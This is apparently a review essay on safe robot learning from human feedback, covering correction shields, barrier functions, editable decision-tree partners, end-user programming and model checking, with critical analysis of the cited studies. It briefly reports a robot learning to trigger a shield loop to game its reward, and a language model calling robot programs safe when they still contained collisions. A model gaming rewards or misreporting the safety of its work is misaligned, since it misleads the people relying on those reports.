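For the salad, the wrong answer was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were still no slices, so the second action triggered the shield again, and the robot entered an endless loop of corrections. The wrong answer for the cake, which was to fetch a bowl, then eggs, then wheat flour, failed in the same way.

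The salad robot then learned to trigger the loop. Activating the shield ended the episode with a single step penalty of 0.04, while exploring further meant more step penalties and risked the penalty of 1 for a wrong delivery. The robot would have done better to fetch and chop a whole tomato itself, since a correct salad after ten steps would have earned roughly 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6, but it settled on triggering the shield before discovering this. A large penalty for triggering the correction prevented this behavior, but an expert had to add it.

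Each loop was visible in the text of its repair, which ended with the action that had just failed. Software could flag such repairs before any retraining and check whether the earlier steps remove the cause of the failure. It should not reject them all, because a sound repair such as "open the door, then go through it" also ends with the failed action.

The coffee repair was harder to recognise as wrong. Whenever the robot was about to enter the carpet, the shield moved it one tile down, one right and one up. The first detour took it onto the carpet again, which triggered a second detour that happened to end at the delivery tile. The robot learned faster with this shield than with the correct one and earned a higher reward, partly because of the room's layout and partly because the discount on replacements counted a three-move detour as a single step.

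In a larger room, the same moves might carry the robot away from its goal. The reward did not reveal this problem because it was based only on steps and delivered coffee, with no extra penalty for entering the carpet. Someone choosing between the two shields by their learning curves would have kept the wrong one.

### Whether the proposed remedies would work

Van Waveren and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each person has a 61% chance of being right, as with the cake and the coffee, and they answer independently, the majority is right about 70% of the time with five people and about 87% with 25. The answers may not be independent, though, because everyone sees the same picture and may misread it in the same way.

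Voting also requires software to detect when two answers agree. Van Waveren and colleagues grouped the answers by cosine similarity, which here measures how many words two answers share. This method put 52 of the 55 correct answers in the correct groups, but also 11 of the 29 wrong ones. A shield made from a random answer in those groups would be wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 35% without grouping.

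An obvious weakness of the method is that it can rate opposite rules as similar because they share words. "Never move onto the carpet" and "always move onto the carpet" share four of five words and have a similarity of 0.8, which is higher than the average of 0.6 between correct answers in the coffee task. "Avoid carpeted tiles" has a similarity of 0 to both, although it means nearly the same as the first. Wrong answers can also resemble each other, as in the coffee task, where two groups of them came from people who had copied parts of the instructions.

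A second proposal is to count the shield's consecutive interventions, which would catch the endless loops. The coffee shield intervened only twice in a row, so a limit of three would miss that case, and a limit of one would raise many false alarms.

A high intervention count also doesn't show whether the shield or the policy is at fault. In a simulated task in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy kept reaching for an onion while a shield kept steering the gripper away from nearby hazardous bottles. Each intervention was correct, but the robot made no progress. Removing the shield for intervening so often would have been dangerous, and it was better to retrain the policy on the shield's corrections. *Follow the STARs* (2025) observes that shields added to trained policies have mostly enforced only safety, and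 proposes shields that can also require progress towards a goal.

Checking what a repair achieved is more informative than counting repairs. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot tries a repair, and an AI model judges whether it fixed that stage of the task. The system discards the attempt after three failed retries, and the policy learns only from accepted repairs. A robot trained this way would not have learned from the salad and cake loops, but it might have learned the coffee detour because the coffee did arrive.

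The third proposal is to test each repaired robot in a set of scenes. Even one scene with the carpet in a different place could reveal the fault in the coffee repair, if the test also records whether the robot touched the carpet.

All of these remedies assume that the people asking for the repair know what a good outcome looks like. In the cake task, "use almond flour" counted as correct, but almond flour could be life-threatening for a household member with a nut allergy. Under the second rule, the robot would make the swap every time the wheat flour ran out. The table compares how the remedies would handle this case and the three wrong repairs.

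| Remedy | Endless loops | Coffee detour | Almond flour and an allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Probably catches them | Probably catches it | Misses it, because most people suggest almond flour |
| Counting interventions | Catches them | Only with a very low limit | Misses it |
| Test scenes | Catch them | Catch it if the layout varies | Only if a scene includes the allergy |

### Limits that differ from person to person

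Some rules, such as how close a robot's arm may come to a person, have no single correct answer because they depend partly on comfort. *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (Pek, 2022) describes a shield with an adjustable number, such as the minimum distance to people. After the robot trains, people rate its behaviour from very unsafe to very safe, and the software uses the ratings to update the number and then trains the robot again.

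The update is a weighted average of the old limit and the limits implied by the ratings. Suppose the old limit is 1.0 m and has the same weight as one rating, and four people's ratings each imply 1.4 m. The new limit is (1.0 + 4 × 1.4) ÷ 5 = 1.32 m. If one of the four ratings had mistakenly implied 0.2 m, the new limit would be 1.08 m. One mistaken rating shifts the limit without replacing it, unlike a wrong rule in the kitchen. In a simulated landing task with simulated raters, the limit still reached the right value when half the ratings were random, but needed more training. However, averaging also overrides people who want more distance than others do.

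Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, let each person demonstrate their own limits. Their system, SECURE, learns a control barrier function, a function *h* that assigns a number to every state of the robot and its surroundings. It has to meet three conditions:

1. *h*(*s*) ≥ 0 for every state *s* that the person demonstrated as safe.
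2. *h*(*s*) < 0 for every state that the person demonstrated as nearly dangerous.
3. Wherever *h*(*s*) ≥ 0, the robot's next action satisfies (*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)) ÷ Δ*t* + *α*(*h*(*s*)) ≥ 0.

In the third condition, *s*′ is the next state, Δ*t* is the length of a time step, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The condition limits how quickly *h* may fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero. Suppose *h* is the distance to a person's arm minus 0.3 m, and *α*(*h*) = *h*. At 0.8 m, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m per second. At 0.4 m it may approach at only 0.1 m per second, and at 0.3 m it has to stop approaching. The robot therefore slows as it nears the arm, whereas a check of its next position alone could let it approach too fast to brake in time.

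The second condition uses nearly dangerous states so that nobody has to demonstrate an injury. A person can hold their arm as close to a stationary robot as they would accept, and the robot learns to stay outside that boundary. While the robot works, SECURE samples actions from the policy, discards those that break the third condition, and averages the rest. If the average breaks the condition, SECURE uses the closest safe action.

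Unlike the kitchen rules, this *h* is a neural network, so nobody can read the boundary it has learned. Yang and colleagues checked one such network on a simple simulated problem with a known correct answer. It classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe, even though its training examples were labelled correctly.

They also tested the effect of wrong labels and reported strong performance with up to 50% of them flipped. This is hard to accept as it stands. If half the labels in a balanced set are flipped at random, a state labelled safe is as likely to be unsafe as safe, so the labels give no information about which states are safe.

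### Cutting food and serving coffee

In the first test on a real robot, the robot cut food with a knife while one of the researchers had an arm nearby. The researchers gave the demonstrations themselves. With two ordinary methods of learning from demonstration, the robot finished the task in seven and eight of ten runs, but with both, the knife reached the arm in all ten. With SECURE, the robot waited for the arm to move away. It finished the task in nine of ten runs and never touched the arm.

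That is a large difference, but ten runs are too few to show that contact is rare. If the knife reached the arm in one of every ten runs on average, there would still be about a 35% chance of no contact in ten runs.

In the second test, 12 people taught the robot to put a cup of coffee on a table. They guided its arm through the task, then showed which arm positions and cup angles they considered safe or unsafe. Later, they reached for a book while the robot served the coffee. Yang and colleagues compared policies and barrier functions learned from one person's data with those learned from everyone's.

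| Policy learned from | Barrier function learned from | Task rating (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Everyone's data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's data | Everyone's data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

The best combination used everyone's data for the task and each person's own data for the limits, which makes sense because people largely agree on how to put down a cup but not on how close the robot may come. One participant said of a shared barrier function that "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face".

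The evidence for this is weak. The differences were not statistically significant, and when the policy came from the person's own data, the personal barrier function scored lower than the shared one. Every version used a barrier function, so the ratings can't show how much safer it made people feel.

Yang and colleagues say their method's safety is empirical, not guaranteed. The method treats every state in the task demonstrations as safe, so if a person leans too close while demonstrating the task, the robot will learn that this distance is safe. The method also needs a model that predicts the result of each action.

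### Reading a shield's decisions as decision trees

Engineers often compute shields automatically from a model of the robot's surroundings. The result is usually a large table of permitted actions that is almost as hard to read as the policy. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn such a table into small decision trees.

They first calculate the risk of each action, meaning the probability that it leads to a safety violation within *n* steps even if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards:

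risk(*s*, *a*, *n*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × risk(*s*′, *n* − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′, each weighted by its probability. Someone then sets the highest acceptable risk. A state is safe if every action stays within this limit, critical if only some do, dangerous if none do, and unsafe if the violation has already happened. The shield allows every action within the limit. In a dangerous state, it allows only the action with the lowest risk, whereas van Waveren and colleagues' third rule would leave the robot with no action.

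The explanation comes in up to three trees. In one example, a vehicle is 4 m from an obstacle, and the operator asks why it can't keep its speed:

- The first tree classifies the state as critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 m.
- The second shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is less than 5 m.
- The third traces what would happen otherwise. The vehicle would be 2 m from the obstacle after one step, and even braking would then end in a collision within two more.

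Splitting the explanation keeps each tree small. For a simulated car on a two-lane highway, the shield's table had 3,553 entries, and a single tree for the whole shield had 113 nodes. When the explanation was split, the first-level tree had nine nodes and the second-level trees averaged 33. With three lanes, the table grew to 232,216 entries and the single tree to 555 nodes, but the first-level tree stayed below 70.

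These savings depend partly on people supplying useful tests, such as the distance to the car ahead. Without them, the software must build conditions from raw values such as positions and speeds, which makes the trees larger. Rieder and colleagues measure how explainable a tree is by its number of nodes, and have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

A similar tree for the wrong coffee repair could have shown the fault before retraining. A branch reading "carpet ahead: move down, right, up" doesn't mention where the delivery point is, which should make a careful reader suspicious. But a tree can only explain the rule that the shield enforces. If the model of the kitchen doesn't record allergies, its tree will classify the almond flour as safe, which is accurate according to the model.

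## Users rewriting the decision tree of an AI partner

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), Paleja, Chang and colleagues let people rewrite the decision tree of an AI partner. Fifty people played a cooking game with the partner, and ten of them could edit its tree after each round.

The game, Overcooked-AI, is a common test of cooperation between people and AI. Two cooks share a kitchen and have 200 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. They fetch ingredients, fill a pot, collect a dish and serve the soup, and both receive the same score. In this version both players move at the same time, so the AI can't raise the score by acting faster than the person.

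### Why a player might want a different partner

Paleja and colleagues first tried a published AI partner in a kitchen with a counter in the middle. The person put an ingredient on the counter for the partner to pick up, which saves both players a walk. The partner froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the person stopped handing things over and each player worked alone, the team scored 40.

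The study itself used two other kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass items to each other. In Optional Collaboration, they can work alone, but they score more by sharing. A soup with one ingredient earns 30 points and a mixed soup earns 50, plus a few points for steps along the way. Two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408 together, while two that worked separately scored 306.

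Neural networks trained for this kitchen scored about the same as the two separate workers. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the training caused this. About a third of the practice partners acted at random, so a network did better if it didn't rely on its partner.

### Soft splits, hard splits and pruning

The partner learns its tree by reinforcement learning, in many small adjustments. An ordinary yes-or-no test is hard to improve this way, because a slight change to its threshold usually has no effect at all. Each test in the tree therefore starts as a soft split:

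*y* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*α*(*w*·*x* − *b*)))

Here *x* is a list of 13 facts about the kitchen, each 0 or 1, such as whether the partner is holding an onion. The weights *w* set how much each fact counts, *b* is the threshold, and *α* sets how sharp the split is. The result *y* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *α* is 4, *b* is 0.5, and "holding an onion" has a weight of 1 while all other facts have a weight of 0. Then *y* is about 0.88 when the partner has an onion and 0.12 when it doesn't.

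A soft split can mix all 13 facts, which would make it unreadable, so the software hardens each split by keeping only one fact and rounding the result to yes or no. For example, 0.88 becomes "yes". The software still uses the smooth curve, without rounding, to calculate the next adjustment. The tree a player reads is therefore the policy itself, not a simplified copy made afterwards.

Each leaf holds probabilities for high-level actions, for example 90% "get an onion" and 10% "get a dish". A penalty during training favours leaves that put most of the probability on a few actions. Leaves with a single fixed action would be easier to predict, but trees built that way did not learn to play as well.

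Small trees were also hard to train, so Paleja and colleagues started with 256 leaves and pruned the tree afterwards. Pruning removes two kinds of test that can't change the outcome:

- A test may have a threshold outside the possible range. A fact that is always 0 or 1 can never exceed 1.2, so the answer is always "no".
- A test may repeat one higher up on the same path. Once the tree has established that the partner is holding an onion, asking again gives the same answer.

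After pruning, the tree for Forced Coordination had two leaves and the tree for Optional Collaboration had three. Pruning did not change how either tree behaved, but it could change the effect of a later edit. Suppose pruning removes a second "holding an onion?" test just above the action "put onion in pot". If a player then replaces the first test with "is the pot empty?", the partner will try to put an onion in the pot even when it isn't holding one. The repeated test would have prevented this, much as the repeated distance check protected the factory robot when a user moved its "stop" branch.

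### What the editor allowed, and how the study compared it

In the editor, players could add or remove tests, choose which fact each test used, and change the actions in the leaves and their probabilities. The tree could grow to four tests deep, or 16 leaves, and there was no time limit. Players saw the finished tree before the next round, but the editor did not simulate it or check it for contradictions, so edits were first tried out in the next round of the game. Paleja and colleagues suggest adding both simulation and a contradiction check.

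Ten people took part in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Partner's policy | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The player sees the tree and can change it |
| Automatic retraining | Tree | Software retrains the tree for five minutes and shows the player the result |
| Viewing | Tree | The player sees the tree but can't change it |
| Hidden tree | Tree | The player sees nothing |
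| Neural partner | Neural network | The player sees nothing |

To retrain the tree automatically, the software built a model of the player from recent rounds and trained the tree to work with that model. If the new tree did worse in simulation, the software kept the old one. The neural partner had trained with 96 practice partners of varying skill.

Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen, with the kitchens in random order, and aimed for the highest score in the fourth round. Within each kitchen, the first four conditions started from the same tree, so differences between them can show the effect of editing or viewing. The neural partner was stronger from the start. In Forced Coordination, the tree scored about 315 and the network 403 when playing with the simulated partners from their training. In Optional Collaboration, the tree scored 171 and the network 295.

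### Editing helped in one kitchen, and viewing in neither

The table shows which condition scored significantly higher in the fourth round.

| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and viewing | No significant difference | Editing |
| Editing and hidden tree | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Viewing and hidden tree | No significant difference | No significant difference |
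| Neural partner and editing | Neural partner | No significant difference |
| Neural partner and viewing | Neural partner | Neural partner |
| Neural partner and hidden tree | Neural partner | Neural partner |
| Neural partner and automatic retraining | Just short of significance | Neural partner |

Paleja and colleagues draw the same overall conclusions from each player's best round. The benefit of editing is evidence for editable models, but that evidence is less secure than it first looks. If viewing the tree makes no difference, then editing it should beat hiding it as clearly as it beats only viewing it, and in the fourth round it did not.

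The study found no measurable benefit from viewing the tree. A tree with two or three leaves contains only one or two tests, which players may be able to work out from a few rounds of play, and seeing the tree gave them no way to fix it. With ten people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. A longer tree might give players more to learn from, though it would also take more effort to read.

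The neural partner did best overall, but this doesn't show that readable partners have to be worse, because the two kinds of partner also differed in starting strength and training method. In Optional Collaboration, the editing group's final performance did not differ significantly from the neural group's, even though its tree was much weaker at the start.

None of the groups came near the 408 points that two hand-written programs scored playing together in that kitchen. This is a poor result for the learned partners, because the programs followed a simple strategy of sharing ingredients. But Paleja and colleagues don't report what a person would score with one of the programs, and they tried the strategy only in Optional Collaboration.

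### A drop after the first edits

In Forced Coordination, the editing group's average score fell after the first round and rose again by the fourth. Paleja and colleagues relate this to psychologist Bruce Tuckman's theory of human teams, in which performance drops while members work out how to cooperate. Another possible reason is that players made some bad edits at first and needed more rounds to notice and repair them. The pattern may also be due to chance, since no group in this kitchen improved significantly over the four rounds.

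Players' scores varied widely around the average. In rounds three and four, several people in the editing group scored higher than anyone with the neural partner. Ratings of the editor varied just as much, with a mean usability score of 58 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 28. Some people rated it above 75 and others below 35.

In Optional Collaboration, both editing and automatic retraining led to significant improvement over the rounds. People familiar with decision trees improved more, while gaming experience made no significant difference to scores. The analysis of familiarity pools all five conditions, including two in which participants never saw a tree, so familiarity may partly reflect general technical skill. The participants were 18 to 32 years old and mostly engineering students, so people without a technical background would probably find the editor harder to use.

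A bad edit in this game only lowered the score, and the player could undo it after the next round. The score also counted only progress with the soups, so a player could not break a safety rule. The study therefore tests whether people can make a partner more useful, but not whether they would keep it safe while doing so. A higher score would not show that the partner was safe, since van Waveren and colleagues' coffee robot earned more reward with a wrong repair than with the correct one. With a real robot, the dip after the first edits would be the most dangerous period, because an untested change would be running next to a person for the first time.

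Later work tries to start with a better tree. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a language model to produce a tree for the same game. One part of the tree infers what the teammate is doing, and another chooses the partner's action. In one kitchen, the software, rather than a user, found a branch that made the partner fetch a dish too early, while the pot still needed ingredients, and proposed changes to it. A person can inspect the original and revised trees.

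### Which programming style people get right

Paleja and colleagues gave everyone in the editing group the same kind of tree. Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of telling a robot what to do. They recruited 409 people online, about a third of whom had some programming experience. Each person used one of the four styles to program three of ten household tasks, such as delivering coffee to someone in an unknown room. They dragged blocks together on a screen to build programs that a simulated robot ran, and they could test the programs before submitting them.

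| Style | What the user specifies | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Steps in order, with loops and conditions | 72% | 6.2 | 68 |
| Trigger-action | Rules of the form "if this happens, do that" | 68% | 10.2 | 69 |
| Goals only | The desired outcomes and their priority | 60% | 2.8 | 62 |
| Goals, states and actions | The outcomes, plus what the robot should sense and which actions it may try | 51% | 8.7 | 54 |

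In the last two styles, the robot works out its own actions by reinforcement learning. Sequential programs were correct significantly more often than goals-only programs, and the last style did significantly worse than all the others. The goals-only programs were by far the shortest, but short programs were no more likely to be correct.

These figures may be slightly too high. For tasks with a random starting situation, a program counted as correct if it worked in five simulated runs. If a toy is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, a program that handles only three of them still has about a 24% chance of passing.

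In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayalew and colleagues argue that stating goals works better when there are many possible situations. They report that goals-only programs were correct more often than trigger-action programs on the task of finding a toy in an unknown room. However, the paper's supplement lists no significant difference between any two programming styles on that task, so this advantage is doubtful.

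According to the supplement, the most common mistake in every style except the last was overlooking a situation that could arise in the task, which appeared in 45% to 48% of the wrong solutions. For example, several people were supposed to handle either coffee or mail, whichever appeared, but wrote a program for only one. In the trigger-action style, about a third of the people with wrong programs had written conflicting rules, so the robot's behaviour varied from run to run.

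People using goals also had trouble accounting for the limits of what the robot could sense. The robot could see only the room it was in and did not remember the others. To have it clear the toys from the kitchen, a user had to describe the robot standing in the kitchen and seeing no toys there, which is an odd way to state the goal. Participants in Eiband and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they relied on seeing a block that the robot could detect only by touch.

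One task resembled a safety rule. The robot had to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person came in. In the goals-only style, a high-priority goal is worth 5 points, a medium one 3 and a low one 1. If the user gives "be in the kitchen" and "no person in the room" the same high priority, the robot earns 5 points whether it stays with the person or leaves, so it has no clear reason to leave. If "be in the kitchen" has medium priority instead, leaving earns 5 points and staying earns 3. Fifteen people failed to set a clear order of priorities. A program with this mistake is still easy to read, and both of its goals are correct.

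People weren't very good at judging their own programs either. Their average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 for trigger-action programs, although almost a third of those were wrong. With the hardest style, it was still 3.6, although only half the programs worked.

### Detailed blocks or a few sliders

Giving users more control can also change how they see the robot. *Balancing User Control and Perceived Robot Social Agency*, a 2025 study with 57 people, compared detailed programming blocks, a form with a few broad settings, and no customisation. The University of Chicago describes the setting as a conference room furnished like a living room, where a Stretch robot took people's bags, chatted with them and brought snacks.

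Both the blocks and the form helped the robot match people's preferences. The form made the interaction more engaging, and people who used it were more likely than those who used the blocks to see the robot as an intelligent social being. These results don't measure whether the settings were safe. The effect may also depend on the robot's body, as *Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found when people customised a robot's personality.

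The settings people chose bear more directly on safety. In *Balancing User Control and Perceived Robot Social Agency*, Zhang, Queiroz and Sebo (2025) let users set the robot's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m per second and its stopping distance from 0.6 to 1.4 m. Users chose the fastest speed in 15 of 36 cases with the form and in 20 of 120 with the blocks. Most of the speed settings in the blocks were 0.3 m per second, perhaps because people left many of them unchanged.

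After one session with the robot, 12 of the 18 people using the form changed the robot's speed, and all 12 made it faster. With the blocks, 25 of 29 speed changes were increases. Changes to the stopping distance were mixed. Seven of 11 changes in the form made the robot stop closer, while 15 of 26 changes in the blocks made it stop farther away.

The robot's speed and the distance at which it stops need checking together. If the robot failed to stop at 1.0 m while moving at 0.3 m per second, it would reach the person in 3.3 seconds. At 0.6 m and 0.5 m per second, it would take only 1.2 seconds. Neither interface offered a higher speed or a shorter distance, so a designer could test the second combination before letting users adjust anything.

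## Checking robot programs before they run

A designer can test one combination of speed and stopping distance in an afternoon. A program with several steps, conditions and time limits can run in more ways than anyone can try by hand, so researchers have built software that does the checking. The software needs:

- a model of the program, which lists what the robot can do next in each situation
- a model of the surroundings, which lists what people and objects can do
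- a specification, which states what the robot must always, never or eventually do

The program alone doesn't determine whether a robot drops a cup, because that also depends on whether somebody is holding it.

### Always, never and eventually

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model, a transition system. It has states, actions that lead from one state to another, one or more starting states, and a list of the facts that hold in each state. A run of the robot is a sequence of states, and linear temporal logic is a notation for writing rules about such sequences. It adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

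| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □*p* ("always *p*") | *p* holds now and at every later moment |
| ◇*p* ("eventually *p*") | *p* holds now or at some later moment |
| *p* U *q* ("*p* until *q*") | *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* holds at every moment before that |

"Never *p*" is written □¬*p*, or "always not *p*". Engineers call a rule about what must never happen a safety property, and a rule about what must eventually happen a liveness property. A test can show that a robot has broken a safety property, for example if the robot drops a cup it must never drop. But a robot that is still waiting after an hour hasn't broken the rule that it must eventually move, because it could still move later.

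A small slip in a formula can change its meaning. In an example by Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot must never enter the conference room while it is in use. They print this rule as □*C*busy ⇒ ¬*C*. By the usual convention, □ applies only to what comes directly after it, so the formula means that if the room is in use forever, the robot is not in it at the start. The intended rule needs brackets, as in □(*C*busy ⇒ ¬*C*). A reader can tell what they meant from their explanation, but a checker would use only the formula.

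### A handover program with one unsafe edit

Suppose a robot brings a person a cup of hot coffee. Its program is a state machine with five states.

| State | What the robot does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Picks up the cup | To Approach, once it has the cup |
| Approach | Moves to the person | To Offer, once the person can reach the cup |
| Offer | Holds the cup out | To Release, once it senses that the person is holding the cup |
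| Release | Opens the gripper | To Retreat |
| Retreat | Moves back | Stays here |

The model of the surroundings contains one fact, which is whether the person is holding the cup. The person can take hold at any moment during Offer, including the moment the robot leaves that state, and then keeps hold. There are two rules:

1. □(release ⇒ holding): the robot never opens its gripper unless the person is holding the cup.
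2. ◇retreat: the robot eventually retreats.

Model checking explores every run the model allows. It either confirms a rule or returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the rule. With five program states and two possibilities for the person, there are ten combinations, and this program can reach six of them. It reaches Release only when the person is holding the cup, so the first rule passes. The second rule fails. In the counterexample, nobody takes the cup and the robot stays in Offer forever.

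A user who sees this adds a time limit of ten seconds to Offer. Only Release leads to Retreat, so the user sends the robot to Release when the time runs out. The second rule now passes, provided the model records that ten seconds do run out. The first rule fails, and the checker returns this run:

| Step | Program state | Is the person holding the cup? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch | No |
| 2 | Approach | No |
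| 3 | Offer, until the time runs out | No |
| 4 | Release | No |

The robot drops the coffee. Testing the edit with a colleague who takes the cup within two seconds would not have revealed this fault, because the handover would have worked every time.

The user could instead send the robot from Offer straight to Retreat. The program then passes both rules, but if the person closes their hand on the cup just as the time runs out, the robot pulls hot coffee away from them. Neither rule forbids this. Forbidding it takes a new rule and a new fact in the model, because "Retreat, person holding the cup" currently describes both a successful handover and the robot pulling on a cup the person is holding. The model has to record whether the gripper is open, which doubles the number of combinations to 20. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles it again, so with 20 such facts the five-state program has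 about 5.2 million combinations.

The result also assumes that people keep hold of the cup. If the model allows them to let go at any time, even the original program breaks the first rule, because someone may let go just as the gripper opens. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) describes this as assume-guarantee reasoning. The guarantee no longer holds once a person does something the assumption rules out.

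In verified authoring, software checks a robot's behaviour while someone is still designing it. This approach largely began with RoVer, a tool that Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues presented in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (2018). The designer combines ready-made blocks such as "ask" and "handoff", each of which is a small transition system. A model checker runs in the background and reports violations of social norms, such as interrupting a person or continuing to greet someone who has already acknowledged the robot. In a study with nine application developers, the checks made them better at identifying violations. Later researchers, including some from the RoVer team, brought similar checks to people without a background in application development.

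### Checking the movement of the arm

In the handover model, Approach is a single state that doesn't include the arm's speed or where the gripper points. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) checks the movement itself. The user describes a task in a chat window, and the language model GPT-4o writes a program from ready-made commands such as "move to" and "open gripper". The program runs in a simulator, which records the position of every part of the arm at each time step. Up to five checking programs, called critics, then inspect the recording.

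| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | Speed of each part of the arm | Above the recommended speed | Above the robot's maximum |
| Collision | Distance from the gripper to objects | Too close | Gripper overlaps an object |
| Tool pose | How fast the gripper moves in the direction its fingers point, as if to spear something | High score | Higher score |
| Pinch point | Gaps between parts of the arm that could trap a hand | Small gap | Smaller gap |
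| Space use | Volume the arm occupies during the task | More than half the allowed workspace | Outside the workspace |

The critic calculates a point's speed by dividing the distance it moved between two steps by the time between them. If a point on the wrist moves 6 cm in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 1.2 m per second. This triggers a warning if the recommended limit is 1 m per second, as in one of the paper's examples. The user can press a "Fix" button, which sends the warning to the language model with a suggestion, such as slowing down the "move to" action. The model returns a revised program.

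The collision critic covers only the gripper, so it would miss the arm's elbow knocking over a bottle. None of the critics accounts for people, so the software doesn't check whether the arm would hit someone, though slow movement and wide gaps make it less dangerous to anyone nearby.

Kim and colleagues first tested whether the language model could apply these rules by itself. They put the rules in its instructions and asked it to revise any program that might break them. It often described its programs as safe when they still contained collisions or excessive speeds. Across three tasks, the programs it checked itself scored an average of 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.7 when separate critics inspected the movement. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model stopped after an average of 2.3 attempts when it judged its own work, but used all five with the critics. Neither method reliably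 removed pinch points.

### What 18 people did with the critics

For the main study, Kim and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 19 to 68 through a university mailing list. Nine used the full system and nine used a version without critics. After a ten-minute tutorial, each person had ten minutes for each of three tasks with a UR3e robot arm: recycling objects, sorting apples by ripeness and preparing breakfast. The researchers then ran all five critics on every program and gave 2 points for no issue, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error.

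| Task | Average score with critics | Without critics | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.8 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Sorting | 6.7 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Breakfast | 5.6 | 3.9 | No |

The critics helped, but many faults remained. Recycling programs written with their help lost 3.2 points on average, roughly one error and one warning each. The scores don't show which faults these were, and they don't reliably reflect how serious a fault is. A program whose only fault is a collision scores 8, while one with three mild warnings scores 7.

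The group with critics also had an advantage in the scoring, which used the same critics that had already given them feedback on what to change. Kim and colleagues did not compare the critics' results with the judgement of robotics experts. The score also ignores whether the robot finished the task, so an arm that barely moved could score very well. One participant's robot got stuck because the automatic fix kept it from touching an object when the robot only needed to move above the object.

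People relied on the critics to very different degrees. One admitted to "being kind of lazy" and pressing the fix buttons without examining the changes. Another barely used the critics until the task worked, then treated safety as fine-tuning. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) mentions that people new to programming similarly tend to put efficiency and ease ahead of robustness. Three participants wanted more control than the fix buttons gave them and often preferred to type their own corrections.

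Someone else ignored the speed warnings because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier. This could be a good reason, but the program doesn't record it, and the next user may run the program on an open bench. The study also didn't test whether people who relied on the fix button would notice a fault that the critics had missed. That question matters more than how much people liked the buttons, because the collision critic doesn't check most of the arm.

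### Checking plans against the user's own rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users supply their own rules, whereas the researchers wrote the rules for RoboCritics in advance. The user describes a planning problem and its rules in ordinary language. GPT-4 writes a plan and separately translates the rules into temporal logic. The user reads an English version of each translated rule and ticks the ones that are right. A model checker then checks the plan against the ticked rules and lists any that the plan breaks. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts to produce a valid plan.

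The translation is a weak point. One of the paper's example rules is that a dinner party takes place on Wednesday at 6 p.m. The formula requires only that the party happen *eventually* once that time comes, so a party on Friday would satisfy it. Another rule is that the cook must not brown the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. Its formula puts "always" in front of "not browning until mixing". Read literally, this allows browning only during mixing, and rejects a plan that mixes first and browns afterwards. A user who sees only a sensible English sentence would approve either rule.

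Users can also set how strictly each rule applies. VeriPlan checks each plan against a sample of the rules and is less likely to include rules with lower settings. One participant chose 70% for the rule that no patient may travel without an escort. If this setting were the chance of including the rule, about three in ten checks would leave it out.

A failed check shows only that one plan breaks a rule, so a user who sees several failures may relax a rule too soon. In one of the test problems, a counsellor has to escort three members of a family to another room, one at a time. One of the three must never be left alone with either of the others. This is the old puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, and it can be solved without breaking any rule. The counsellor takes the person who conflicts with both others, returns, takes a second person, and brings the first one back. The counsellor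 then takes the third person, returns, and fetches the first one again. In the paper's example, however, the user sees several plans fail and relaxes a rule so that the counsellor could escort two people at once.

Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions, each on two of three planning problems. They rated the quality of the plans, usefulness, satisfaction and ease of use. The table shows the *p*-value wherever the full system scored significantly higher. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the versions were equal.

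| Full system compared with | Quality of plans | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strictness sliders | Not significant | 0.047 | Not significant |
| No confirmation of rules | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
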